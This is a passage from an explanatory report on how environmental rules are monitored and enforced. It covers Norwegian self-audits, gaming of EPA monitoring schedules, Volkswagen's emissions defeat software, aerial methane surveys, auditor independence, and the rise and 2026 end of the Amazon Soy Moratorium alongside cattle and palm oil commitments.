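Norway's environmental agency asked some companies to audit themselves, whereas Gujarat's auditors were separate firms. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) uses random assignment to test whether the Norwegian companies told the truth. About 2,000 companies imported electronics, toys, construction products and other goods from Asia that might contain hazardous substances. Between 2008 and 2010 the agency carried out 534 audits, choosing at random which firms to audit and how. In 420 audits the company filled in a form and posted it back, and in the other 114 an official visited and filled in the same form.

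Officials found at least one violation at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the firms that audited themselves reported information showing one. Since the agency had chosen the type of audit at random, this implies that self-audits missed around 44% of the violators that visits would have found. (Telle's working paper says that self-audits found 80% fewer, but 80% is how many more the visits found.)

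Some of these firms may have misunderstood the rules rather than hidden violations, but for a regulator, a form from a confused company is no more reliable than one from a dishonest company. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits might have missed mainly minor ones.

Audits seem to have improved firms' later behaviour. Of the firms the agency had audited the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of the others. Visits lowered the rate by 28 percentage points and self-audits by 12. Some of this improvement may not be real, because most of the later audits were also self-audits, and a firm that had completed the form once may have learned which answers cause trouble. Telle controlled for the type of later audit and found a similar effect, but that doesn't rule out such learning.

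The agency also sent some companies, chosen at random, a letter saying that it would carry out many more audits and could report serious violations to the police. The letter had no detectable effect. The violation rate was 41% among firms that got it and 33% among those that did not, a gap that could be due to chance. Telle suggests that the agency's leniency was to blame. It usually gave violators a warning and a chance to fix the problem, so a company lost little by waiting until it was caught. This is a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation, because gentle first steps may win cooperation from firms that inspectors have caught while giving other firms a reason to wait.

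Fewer violations also don't necessarily mean less pollution. In an earlier study without random assignment, Telle found that a higher chance of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions, a result he called puzzling.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

In the United States, local air monitors often run only one day in six. This saves money, since a monitor costs about $41,000 a year if it runs every day and about $21,000 if it runs every sixth day. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead, so everyone can know which days will be measured. If a county's air pollution exceeds the national limits, its factories face stricter rules and the state can lose federal money for roads.

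In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five days between them. He found that particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% in counties whose recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, but there was almost no gap in the same counties after a period of clean air.

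The monitoring days were not assigned at random, but it is hard to think of anything other than the monitoring schedule that would make the air cleaner every sixth day. Weekends can't explain it, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed. The satellite measures pollution less directly than a monitor on the ground. It records haze in the whole column of air over an area ten kilometres square, once a day at about 10:30 in the morning. This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it should not make the air look cleaner on the days the EPA scheduled for monitoring.

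Cities may also have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. Zou studied 346 cities and metropolitan areas that issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a day when the monitors were running. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in places with many makers of wood products, an industry that pollutes heavily and often runs below full capacity, so it can slow down for a day.

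The average gap of 1.6% is small, and most of the country's air quality readings are probably roughly accurate. But the gap is larger in counties near the limit, where an accurate reading is most likely to change what the government does.

Local officials can also turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had forecast bad air. They then tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Dirty air may sometimes cause equipment to fail, so the pattern does not prove intent at every site.

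### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how large the gap between reported and actual pollution can become when the polluter knows exactly what a test looks like. Carmakers had to show that a new model met American limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog, by running it through a standard driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its engine software to detect the cycle from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

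The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, discovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions without looking for fraud. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted to show that this was possible. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three cars and drive them on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' results.

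The engineers measured the gap but could not explain it. California's air regulator and the EPA questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The EPA said about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, and Volkswagen put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

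The laboratory tests were accurate but failed because Volkswagen could predict them, as counties could predict the EPA's monitoring days. The outsiders measured at a time and in a way that the software was not programmed to recognize, so they succeeded. But Volkswagen's admission came more than a year after they published their results, and getting it required regulators with the power to keep new cars off the market.

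### Methane measured from the air

Official figures can also be badly wrong even when nobody has lied. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, pipes and tanks. Inventories of these leaks rely heavily on counting valves, compressors and other equipment, then multiplying each count by a typical leak rate, called an emission factor. If one well in a hundred has a stuck valve that leaks a thousand times the usual amount, a rate based on ordinary wells will miss most of the gas.

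Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, combined measurements from individual sites and checked them against readings from aircraft. They estimated that the American oil and gas industry emitted about 60% more methane than the EPA's inventory showed. Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, surveyed six producing regions from the air and found that about 3% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. The measured rate ranged from under 1% in one region to over 9% in another. Fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for more than half of well-site emissions.

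The six regions don't cover the whole country, so the threefold gap is not a national figure. Many aircraft and satellite instruments also miss small leaks, so researchers have to estimate those separately, and each pass records only a moment. A survey can overstate the daily total if crews do most of the maintenance that releases gas during the day, when aircraft fly.

These studies do not show that companies hid their leaks, and the inventories tested include government estimates as well as company data. But a company whose calculated emissions are well below its real emissions has little reason to pay for measurements that would correct the calculation.

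### Who picks the auditor, who pays and who re-checks

Telle suggested that regulators could make self-audits more reliable by requiring companies to hire consultants to approve them. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this would achieve little if companies could choose their consultants. Gujarat already required auditors to be certified and rotated, limited their workload, and threatened to disqualify dishonest ones, yet nearly three in ten readings were false reports of compliance.

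The conflict of interest exists well beyond pollution. The audited party hired the auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, including ISO 14001 certification. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. The problem is politically hard to fix. In 2002 three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change their financial auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

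Assigning auditors at random is easiest when many auditors can do the job, as with taking samples from a chimney. It is harder when an auditor needs months to understand a client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for several years at a time in such cases. Only a few organizations can audit advanced AI systems, so a lottery between them may not be practical, but someone other than the audited company could still choose and pay the auditor.

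Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't have to be expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The fund also has to pay auditors enough to do the work, because an independent auditor who can't afford laboratory tests will still have to guess.

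Re-checking works only if the second measurement covers the outcome of interest. Re-checking the paperwork behind a Responsible Care certificate, for example, would reveal little about a company's emissions. Re-checks also have to be hard to predict. In Gujarat, auditors and plants knew that one in five readings would get a second visit, but not which ones.

The people who re-check the auditors' work need to be independent too. The engineering colleges in Gujarat had little reason to please the plants, because the audit rules barred them from auditing plants of that class. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

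## The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2026

From 2006, the main soy traders used government satellite records of forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon to enforce a promise not to buy soy grown on recently cleared land. Plants in Gujarat could choose and pay the people who measured their pollution, but soy farmers had no such influence over the satellite records. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) calls the moratorium the voluntary supply-chain policy with the largest impact so far. It lasted almost 20 years, until the traders' association withdrew in January 2026.

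### A boycott by nearly all the buyers

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to the destruction of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. McDonald's and Wal-Mart then decided to stop using soy from newly cleared land, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015). By July ABIOVE, which represents the largest traders, and another Brazilian trade association had announced a two-year ban on buying this soy. Together, their members bought 90% of the Amazon's soy.

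The traders renewed the ban every year or two. In 2015 the industry planned to end it in May 2016, by which time it expected government enforcement to be good enough. But in 2016 the parties extended it indefinitely. The Brazilian government also endorsed it.

At first the ban covered land cleared after July 2006. The traders later moved the cut-off to July 2008, to match a date in Brazil's revised Forest Code, the law that limits clearing on private land. This let farmers sell soy from land they had cleared during the pact's first two years.

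*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how a working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies monitored compliance. Each year the group mapped where soy was growing and compared the map with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It used a public register of farm boundaries to identify the landowners, visited some farms, and listed the farms that had broken the rule. Traders had to check the list before buying and refuse soy from any farm on it. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

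The group checked only clearings larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than about 5,000 hectares of soy. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that this monitoring still covered 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season.

The traders' large market share made the ban much more effective. Suppose it costs $1,000 to clear a hectare of forest, which is then worth $3,000 to a soy farmer but only $800 to a cattle rancher. Clearing it for soy makes a $2,000 profit. If nearly all traders refuse soy grown there, the hectare is worth $800 and clearing it loses $200. But if only half of them refuse, the farmer can sell to the other half, and the land is still worth close to $3,000. The same reasoning applies to a rancher who clears forest hoping to sell the pasture to a soy farmer later, so the pact could protect forest on properties that had never grown soy.

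Keeping the pact also cost the soy industry little. Farmers had already cleared between 9.7 million and 15 million hectares of suitable land before the 2008 cut-off, so they could expand onto old pasture. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Traders would probably have found the pact harder to keep if it had stopped their business from growing.

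### Less new soy on cleared forest

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) compared soy expansion before and after the pact. Gibbs said in a statement that 30% of new soy had replaced forest before the pact, compared with about 1% afterwards (quoted in Mongabay, *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation*, 2015).

This is good evidence that farmers followed the rule, but it doesn't show how much forest the rule saved. Suppose soy expands by 100 hectares a year, 30 on cleared forest and 70 on pasture. After the pact, all 100 hectares are on pasture. If the ranchers who sold the extra 30 hectares clear 30 hectares of forest to replace them, the share of new soy on cleared forest falls from 30% to zero, but the same amount of forest is lost.

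Farmers seem to have obeyed the traders' pact more often than the law. The Forest Code generally requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their property as forest. In a draft of their 2026 study, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Rausch and colleagues found that 24% of soy farms (4,783 of 20,226) had less forest than this and had cleared more since July 2008, probably illegally. Violations of the pact were uncommon, but it was also easier to obey, because a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields.

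### Estimating the forest saved

To estimate how much clearing the pact prevented, Heilmayr and colleagues used the fact that it covered only soy in the Amazon rainforest. It did not cover soy in the Cerrado, the large savanna next to the Amazon, or restrict other uses of cleared land. They followed about 279,000 forested points from 2002 to 2016 and used satellite data to see when each was cleared. Some points were on land whose soil and climate suited soy, whether or not anyone grew it there.

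The table shows how the annual clearing rate changed after 2006 in one place compared with another, in percentage points.

| | Change in annual clearing rate |
|---|---|
| **Amazon soy land, compared with other Amazon land** | −0.98 |
| **Amazon soy land, compared with Cerrado soy land** | −0.70 |
| **Cerrado soy land, compared with other Cerrado land** | −0.42 |
| **Estimated effect of the pact, using all the comparisons** | −0.66 |

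The third row is a warning, because clearing of soy land also slowed in the Cerrado, where the pact did not apply. Something else must have discouraged clearing for soy, perhaps stricter law enforcement that affected soy farmers more than ranchers. Heilmayr and colleagues therefore subtracted the change in the Cerrado from the change in the Amazon. Economists call this a triple-difference estimate, because it compares two regions, two kinds of land and two periods. (Simple subtraction gives 0.56 points, and the full model, which also adjusts for other differences between places, gives 0.66.)

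Amazon soy land lost about 1.1% of its forest a year between 2006 and 2016. On this estimate, it would have lost almost 1.8% a year without the pact. Over the ten years, the pact reduced clearing on that land by 35% and saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres.

Clearing rates in the two regions followed similar trends before 2006, which makes the comparison more believable, although the data cover only a few years before the pact. The evidence is still much stronger than that for Responsible Care because it comes from satellites rather than self-reported figures and the estimated effect is large. Rausch and Gibbs worked on both this study and the 2015 one, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

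### Government enforcement as a rival explanation

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was already falling when the pact began. It dropped by 84% between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 to 4,500 square kilometres a year. The federal government had adopted an action plan in 2004 and was using satellite images to send inspectors to places where people were clearing forest. *Naming and Shaming for Conservation*, a study of another Brazilian policy, describes these field operations as an important short-term success. In the state of Pará, public prosecutors helped the environmental agency enforce embargoes on properties with illegal clearing and dealt with meatpackers and supermarkets that had bought beef from illegal sources.

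The government also created new reserves, published a blacklist of the municipalities with the most deforestation, and restricted farm credit for landowners who broke forest rules. Falling crop prices in the late 2000s gave farmers another reason to clear less forest.

Heilmayr and colleagues separated the pact's effect from that of these policies partly by geography. Many of the policies applied across the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado, while the pact applied only in the rainforest. After the 2004 plan, clearing fell by about 0.46 percentage points across the region, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.90. Clearing fell further on Amazon soy land after 2006. The pact's estimated effect also remained after they accounted for the blacklist, the credit rules and satellite monitoring.

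This does not completely rule out government enforcement as an explanation. Inspectors probably worked harder in the rainforest than in the savanna. Comparing soy land with other land inside the rainforest corrects for that only if inspectors treated both kinds of land alike. If they concentrated on the soy frontier, some of the effect attributed to the pact was due to their work.

Even if we accept the estimate, the pact explains only a quarter of the fall in clearing on Amazon soy land, where it should have had its largest effect. Heilmayr and colleagues cite earlier research that found public policies had cut deforestation in the Amazon by 54%. We can't add that to the pact's 35%, because the 35% applies only to land suitable for soy.

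The pact also relied on public institutions. Heilmayr and colleagues compared places in Mato Grosso and Pará by whether the working group monitored them and whether farms were on the public property register. The pact had no detectable effect where there was neither monitoring nor registration. Where it applied, monitoring alone was associated with a fall of 1.14 points in the clearing rate, registration alone with a fall of 1.15, and both together with a fall of 1.53. Registration had no detectable effect in places and years where the pact did not apply.

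These differences may exaggerate the importance of monitoring. The group monitored the municipalities with the most soy, where a ban could prevent the most clearing. Farmers who wanted to sell to the traders also had more reason to register. But the traders probably couldn't have blocked the right farms without knowing where the clearing was or who owned the land.

Later events also suggest that the government had more influence than the pact over total deforestation. Clearing in the Amazon doubled between 2012 and 2019, while the pact remained in force. It fell again after President Lula took office in 2023 and increased policing and satellite monitoring.

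### Where the clearing might have gone

Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that the pact had pushed soy farmers into the nearby Cerrado, since clearing there had not risen more on soy land close to the boundary than on soy land further away. They also found no sign that farmers had moved clearing to parts of the Amazon the working group did not monitor, or that clearing for pasture had increased significantly as soy took over old pasture.

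Farmers could also have cleared the rest of their own land for something other than soy. Heilmayr and colleagues compared soy farms on either side of the boundary and found no significant increase in such clearing on the Amazon farms. Total clearing on those farms fell, possibly because a farmer who cleared forest for cattle could not later convert the pasture to soy.

These tests can detect leakage only if it affects one place more than another. If the pact raised soy prices slightly and led farmers all over Brazil to clear a little more, every comparison area would change together and the tests would miss it. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of world agricultural trade to estimate this wider effect. In the model, the pact prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the Amazon between 2011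 and 2016, but 53% of that clearing moved elsewhere in Brazil. Only about 3% moved abroad, mostly because American farmers grew more soy on existing farmland. The net reduction in clearing worldwide was 180,000 hectares.

Domestic leakage was high in the model because the traders had enough market share to control clearing in only a tenth of Brazil's forests. The result depends on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, and the model tends to understate actual changes in land use. But it is a useful check by a different team, and its estimated saving before leakage, about 82,000 hectares a year, is close to the low end of Heilmayr and colleagues' range. If 53% of their 18,000 square kilometres also leaked, the net saving within Brazil would be about 8,500 square kilometres. This figure is rough because the two studies cover different years, but it is still a substantial area of forest.

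Some farmers evaded the moratorium. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that in 2018 farmers were growing soy on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after the cut-off. They could sell this soy through intermediaries, and only 45% of traders wrote the moratorium's rules into their contracts with these indirect suppliers.

### How the pact ended

Soy farmers had long objected to the pact, and in 2019 members of President Bolsonaro's government joined them in criticising it. Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, later passed a law to penalise companies that took part, but the Supreme Court suspended it while a legal challenge proceeded. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, then opened an investigation, which the Nelson Institute at the University of Wisconsin dates to August 2025. According to Grist, CADE ordered the companies to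 stop complying with the pact or face heavy fines. An encyclopaedia article, *Amazon Soy Moratorium*, reports that CADE decided in late September that the suspension of the pact would take effect on 1 January 2026.

The complaint was that the traders had acted as a cartel. Competition law usually stops rival companies from agreeing on prices or on whom to do business with, so that a supplier treated badly by one buyer can go to another. The pact deliberately took that choice away from farmers who cleared forest by having nearly all the buyers apply the same rule and use the same list. A pact among a few small buyers would have worried the authority less but saved little forest.

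Rausch and colleagues tested whether the traders used the pact to push down prices. They compared average prices paid to farmers in Amazon municipalities with those in nearby Cerrado municipalities and found no systematic difference. This is evidence against general price-fixing, but not against harm to individual farmers. Their draft acknowledges that farmers on the blocked list may have received less while others received more, leaving the average unchanged. To meet the authority's concerns, environmental groups proposed changing how the pact was governed and how it handled information.

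Mato Grosso's law, which withdrew tax benefits from companies whose environmental commitments went beyond legal requirements, finally took effect on 1 January 2026. Estimates of what the companies stood to lose vary widely. Lucas Beber, president of the state's soy producers' association, cited state estimates when he told the Associated Press that the benefits were worth about $740 million a year. Grist reports an estimate of $840 million for 2019 to 2024 combined.

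ABIOVE announced its withdrawal on 5 January. Its members could have stayed in the pact individually and given up the tax benefits, but by July the pact's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Free riding helps explain why, since a trader that stayed in alone would have paid more tax than its rivals, who could have bought the soy it refused.

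The legal disputes continued without the traders. A Supreme Court justice had suspended other proceedings about the pact, including CADE's case. In March 2026 the court sent the dispute to mediation, which ended in June without agreement, according to Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026). On 12 August the court ruled that the pact was constitutional, but that states could deny tax benefits to companies that had joined it.

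The Jamaica Gleaner's *Court deals major blow to Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) reports reactions to the ruling. Greenpeace Brazil welcomed the court's recognition of the pact but saw a contradiction in letting states penalise companies for joining such a pact. ABIOVE said the ruling ended years of legal uncertainty and validated voluntary commitments, but it referred to the pact in the past tense. The Mato Grosso producers promised to fight any agreement that restored the restrictions.

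In Mato Grosso, the state paid firms to do less, whereas models of self-regulation usually assume that governments push firms to do more by threatening them with a law. Pressure from customers had probably weakened too. Villoria and colleagues report that the European Union's share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18% to 9% between 2011 and 2017, while China's rose from 68% to 82%. Some European buyers still objected to the withdrawal. DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) reports that 14 of them, including Lidl and Aldi, said they would stop buying soy products that were not fully traceable.

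### The case for ending it

The farmers' main argument was that the pact overrode a law passed by their elected representatives. The Forest Code lets a landowner with enough forest clear up to 20% of a property in the Amazon. The pact made it almost impossible to sell soy grown on land cleared after July 2008, even if the clearing was legal. Beber added that the pact singled out soy farmers and served European customers, who now buy less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports. The companies that imposed the rule also gained better access to foreign markets from it, while farmers lost the use of land they had cleared legally.

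ABIOVE said the pact had "left an undeniable legacy" and that each company would now meet its customers' demands individually, with the Forest Code as the common standard. André Lima, who heads deforestation control at Brazil's environment ministry, called the pact a successful 20-year cycle and pointed out that companies still may not buy soy from illegally cleared land.

Researchers disagree about how much the pact cost farmers. Rausch and colleagues found that it excluded about 739,000 hectares of suitable land that owners had cleared legally, but in their draft, less than 3% of this land is on farms that already grew soy. They also estimate that soy farms have only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, and 1.7 million hectares of eligible cleared land on which they could expand. A policy brief from researchers in Brazil, CSR/UFMG (2026), puts the forest that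 soy farms could legally clear at 835,000 hectares. If that is right, the pact cost soy farmers more than Rausch and colleagues suggest. The brief also calculates that the law requires the same farms to restore or compensate for 4.7 million hectares of forest.

The Forest Code is a weaker deterrent than the pact was, even when the government enforces it. A landowner who breaks the Code can often regularise the property later, whereas the pact permanently excluded land cleared after the cut-off. Federal prosecutors run a separate scheme in Pará, the Green Grains Protocol, to keep illegally grown soy out of the market. Each company does its own monitoring and hires auditors to check a sample of its purchases. Given what happened in Gujarat, letting companies choose their own auditors is a reason for caution.

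### Projections and clearing since the withdrawal

In July 2026 Rausch and colleagues projected that ending the pact would cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a range of roughly 0.7 million to 2.1 million. The figure does not measure deforestation since the withdrawal. According to their draft, about 23.6 million hectares of forest stood on suitable land in the study area, and it had been disappearing at about 0.65% a year while the pact was in force. They added the 0.66 percentage points that Heilmayr and colleagues had estimated as the pact's effect, which roughly doubled the rate. At the higher rate, the forest would lose 3.0 million hectares by 2035 instead of 1.6 million.

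This result assumes that ending the pact would add 0.66 percentage points to the rate of clearing, a figure from a decade when forest was disappearing faster. If the pact instead prevents the same proportion of clearing as it did then, 35%, ending it would raise the rate to only about 1.0%, and the same calculation gives an extra loss of about 0.75 million hectares. Companies' individual promises might reduce the loss further, but the projection leaves out the growth of biofuels, which could increase demand for land.

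Two of the study's authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which had helped run the pact and defended it in court, and WWF-Switzerland provided funding. These interests are a reason for others to check the calculation, which the published method allows them to do.

The Amazon Environmental Research Institute, a Brazilian non-profit, estimated in a preliminary study that ending the pact could raise deforestation by up to 30% by 2045. Lima questioned the study's assumptions and expected total deforestation to keep falling, though more slowly, if enforcement continued. Eduardo Vanin, a soy market analyst, told DW that clearing forest would become easier but that he did not expect a dramatic rise in deforestation.

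So far, deforestation has not risen. In May, NationofChange's *Amazon deforestation falls to eight-year low as scientists warn gains remain fragile* (2026) cited figures from Imazon, a Brazilian research institute. In July, Grist's *Without stronger government action, Brazil's low deforestation in the Amazon* reported that data from Brazil's space agency showed deforestation at its lowest level in a decade.

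These figures are still weak evidence about the effect of ending the pact. Enforcement was strong over the same period, and farmers can first plant soy on land that ranchers cleared after 2008. Ane Alencar, science director at the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, expects this planting to push cattle into new areas of forest, which would take time. Once they have several years of satellite data, researchers could look for the effect by repeating Heilmayr and colleagues' comparison in reverse, to see whether clearing rises more on Amazon soy land than on other Amazon land or in the Cerrado.

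## Cattle, palm oil and timber commitments

The soy traders bought nearly all of the Amazon's soy crop, and soy grows in fixed fields that satellites can monitor. Companies that buy beef, palm oil or timber rarely have both advantages. Cattle are the hardest case, because an animal may live on several ranches before it reaches a slaughterhouse.

### The 2009 cattle agreements

Cattle production causes more than 70% of deforestation in the Amazon, according to The Cattle Site's *Companies' zero-deforestation commitments could halve cattle-driven deforestation in Brazil's Amazon*. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2015), in *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*, describe how campaigners and federal prosecutors both pressured the industry in 2009. Prosecutors in Pará sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses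 that bought from them, and threatened to sue retailers that kept buying from those slaughterhouses.

From July 2009, meatpacking companies in Pará signed legally binding agreements with prosecutors not to buy cattle from properties with new illegal clearing. That October, Brazil's four largest meatpackers (JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin) also signed a pact with Greenpeace, known as the G4 agreement, not to buy cattle from properties with any new clearing, even where it was legal. Both required suppliers to enter their boundaries in the public property register. The agreements with prosecutors were only partly voluntary, since companies that refused to sign risked being taken to court.

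In practice, slaughterhouses checked only the ranches that sold to them directly. Both agreements mentioned the ranches where animals were born or raised, but companies did very little about those ranches.

Suppose a calf is born on a ranch whose owner cleared 50 hectares of forest last year. At eight months old it moves to a second ranch, which is not on the register, and stays there for a year and a half. A third rancher then buys it and fattens it for four months on pasture that has been open since the 1990s. The slaughterhouse checks the third ranch, finds registered boundaries and no recent clearing, and buys the animal. The purchase complies with the agreement, even though the animal spent most of its life on land that would have failed the check.

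Ranchers can also use this gap deliberately. They can fatten cattle on newly cleared land and move them to a clean ranch just before the sale, or sell them to a middleman who owns a clean ranch. Ranchers told Gibbs and colleagues that this was common and accepted, and that the agreements didn't forbid it. Many said that "the cows are not embargoed, only the land". Ranchers who didn't want the trouble could sell to a nearby slaughterhouse with no monitoring system.

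### Cleaner suppliers

Gibbs and colleagues studied four JBS slaughterhouses in south-eastern Pará, using the company's records of nearly 55,000 cattle purchases between 2008 and 2013. They matched 79% of the purchases to registered properties and used satellite maps to check whether the owners had recently cleared forest.

The share of ranches selling to these slaughterhouses that had recent clearing fell from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. Deforestation was falling across the region, so the share would have dropped somewhat anyway. Gibbs and colleagues compared each property with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected all properties in a given year. Before the agreements, recent clearing did not affect whether JBS bought from a ranch. By 2013, recent clearing cut the chance of a purchase by about half.

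Ranchers also registered their land much faster once buyers required it. Pará had made registration compulsory in 2006, but when the G4 companies signed their pact in October 2009, only 2% of these slaughterhouses' purchases came from registered properties. The share reached almost 60% within months and 96% by the end of 2013. Ranches that sold to JBS after the agreements registered about two years earlier than neighbouring ranches that did not, and 85% of interviewed suppliers said they had registered in order to sell to JBS.

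It is less clear whether the agreements led ranchers to clear less forest. Ranches that had begun selling to JBS by 2013 cleared 2.4% of their forest between 2010 and 2012, compared with 4.5% on ranches that had sold to JBS only before the agreements. But JBS was by then avoiding ranches with recent clearing, so its 2013 suppliers would tend to have cleared less even if no rancher had changed plans. About a third of the newer suppliers had almost no forest left to clear. Gibbs and colleagues accept that their study does not establish how much of the reduction the agreements caused.

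Suppose 100 ranches supply a slaughterhouse and 36 of them have recently cleared forest. The slaughterhouse replaces 32 of those with ranches on old pasture. The share of its suppliers with recent clearing falls from 36% to 4%, as it did at JBS. If the 32 rejected ranches find another buyer at the same price, they have no reason to stop clearing, and the agreement saves no forest.

### Whether the forest survived

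Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, studied the forest around slaughterhouses rather than their suppliers. Slaughterhouses in Pará and Mato Grosso came under the agreements at different times, some because a signatory company bought them. These takeovers are a useful natural experiment because they changed the rules for local ranchers for reasons that probably had little to do with how fast the ranchers were clearing forest. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs found no average effect on forest cover around the slaughterhouses by the end of 2014, which they attribute to leakage.

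In a preliminary paper, Moffette and Gibbs concluded that the cattle agreements pushed cattle into areas where soy had previously expanded, which increased competition for land and raised deforestation. This is a reason to judge the soy and cattle promises together, since ranchers and soy farmers want much of the same land.

A later study led by Sam Levy was more favourable. According to a press release, *Companies' zero-deforestation commitments have potential to halve cattle-driven deforestation in Brazilian Amazon* (2023), the study estimated that companies' commitments reduced cattle-driven deforestation by 15% between 2010 and 2018, sparing 7,000 square kilometres of forest. It also projected that a much stricter system, in which every cattle company in the Amazon adopted the policies and fully carried them out, might have spared 24,000 square kilometres, or about half of the clearing.

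Gibbs worked on both the study of JBS's suppliers and the study that found no effect on forests. The results are compatible, and together they show that JBS changed whom it bought from but that this did not save forest on average.

The gap between no effect and 15% is harder to explain, but the years each study covered probably matter. The satellite maps that JBS could use when buying cattle in 2010 and 2011 still included clearing from before the agreements, so Gibbs and colleagues did not expect a full response until 2012. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, whose data end in 2014, therefore covered only about three years in which the system worked as intended, while Levy and colleagues had data for four more. Levy and colleagues also measured clearing for cattle, whereas Alix-Garcia and Gibbs measured all forest cover near the slaughterhouses. A modest reduction in clearing for cattle could be hard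 to detect in total forest cover.

Market share may also explain some of the difference. Re Soil Foundation (2023) quotes Levy and colleagues' finding that the G4 companies had only 26% of the market in Pará, less than half their share in other states. Ranchers they rejected there could often sell to another buyer, although more companies signed the prosecutors' agreements over time. The Cattle Site reports that commitments cover 82% of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon, but this does little to protect the forest if ranchers can sell rejected cattle to buyers who never signed.

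Tracking each animal would help close the gap. Mongabay's *EU bill and new green policies spur progress on Brazil's cattle tracking* (2023) reports that individual tracking is the ideal, but that experts favoured a compromise in the meantime. Brazilian ranchers already file transport records for animal-health purposes when they move cattle between properties. A slaughterhouse could compare those records with the property register and see that the third rancher in the earlier example had bought calves from a ranch with new clearing. The records would not always show where each animal came from. If the third rancher bought 200 calves from ten ranches and sold 100 of them, the slaughterhouse would know only that some of the 100 might have come from cleared land.

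### Certified palm oil

Oil palms stay in one place, so in principle they are easier to trace than cattle. Most companies that promised to buy "sustainable" palm oil have relied on a certificate from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), whose standard is a compromise between companies and campaign groups. By 2017, the RSPO had certified about 20% of the world's palm oil production.

The standard originally banned only some deforestation. For new plantations after November 2005, growers could not clear primary forest (forest that nobody has logged) or land of high conservation value. They could still clear many logged or degraded forests, and plant on smaller areas of peat. They also did not have to publish the boundaries of the land they were supposed to protect, so nobody could use satellite images to check that they did.

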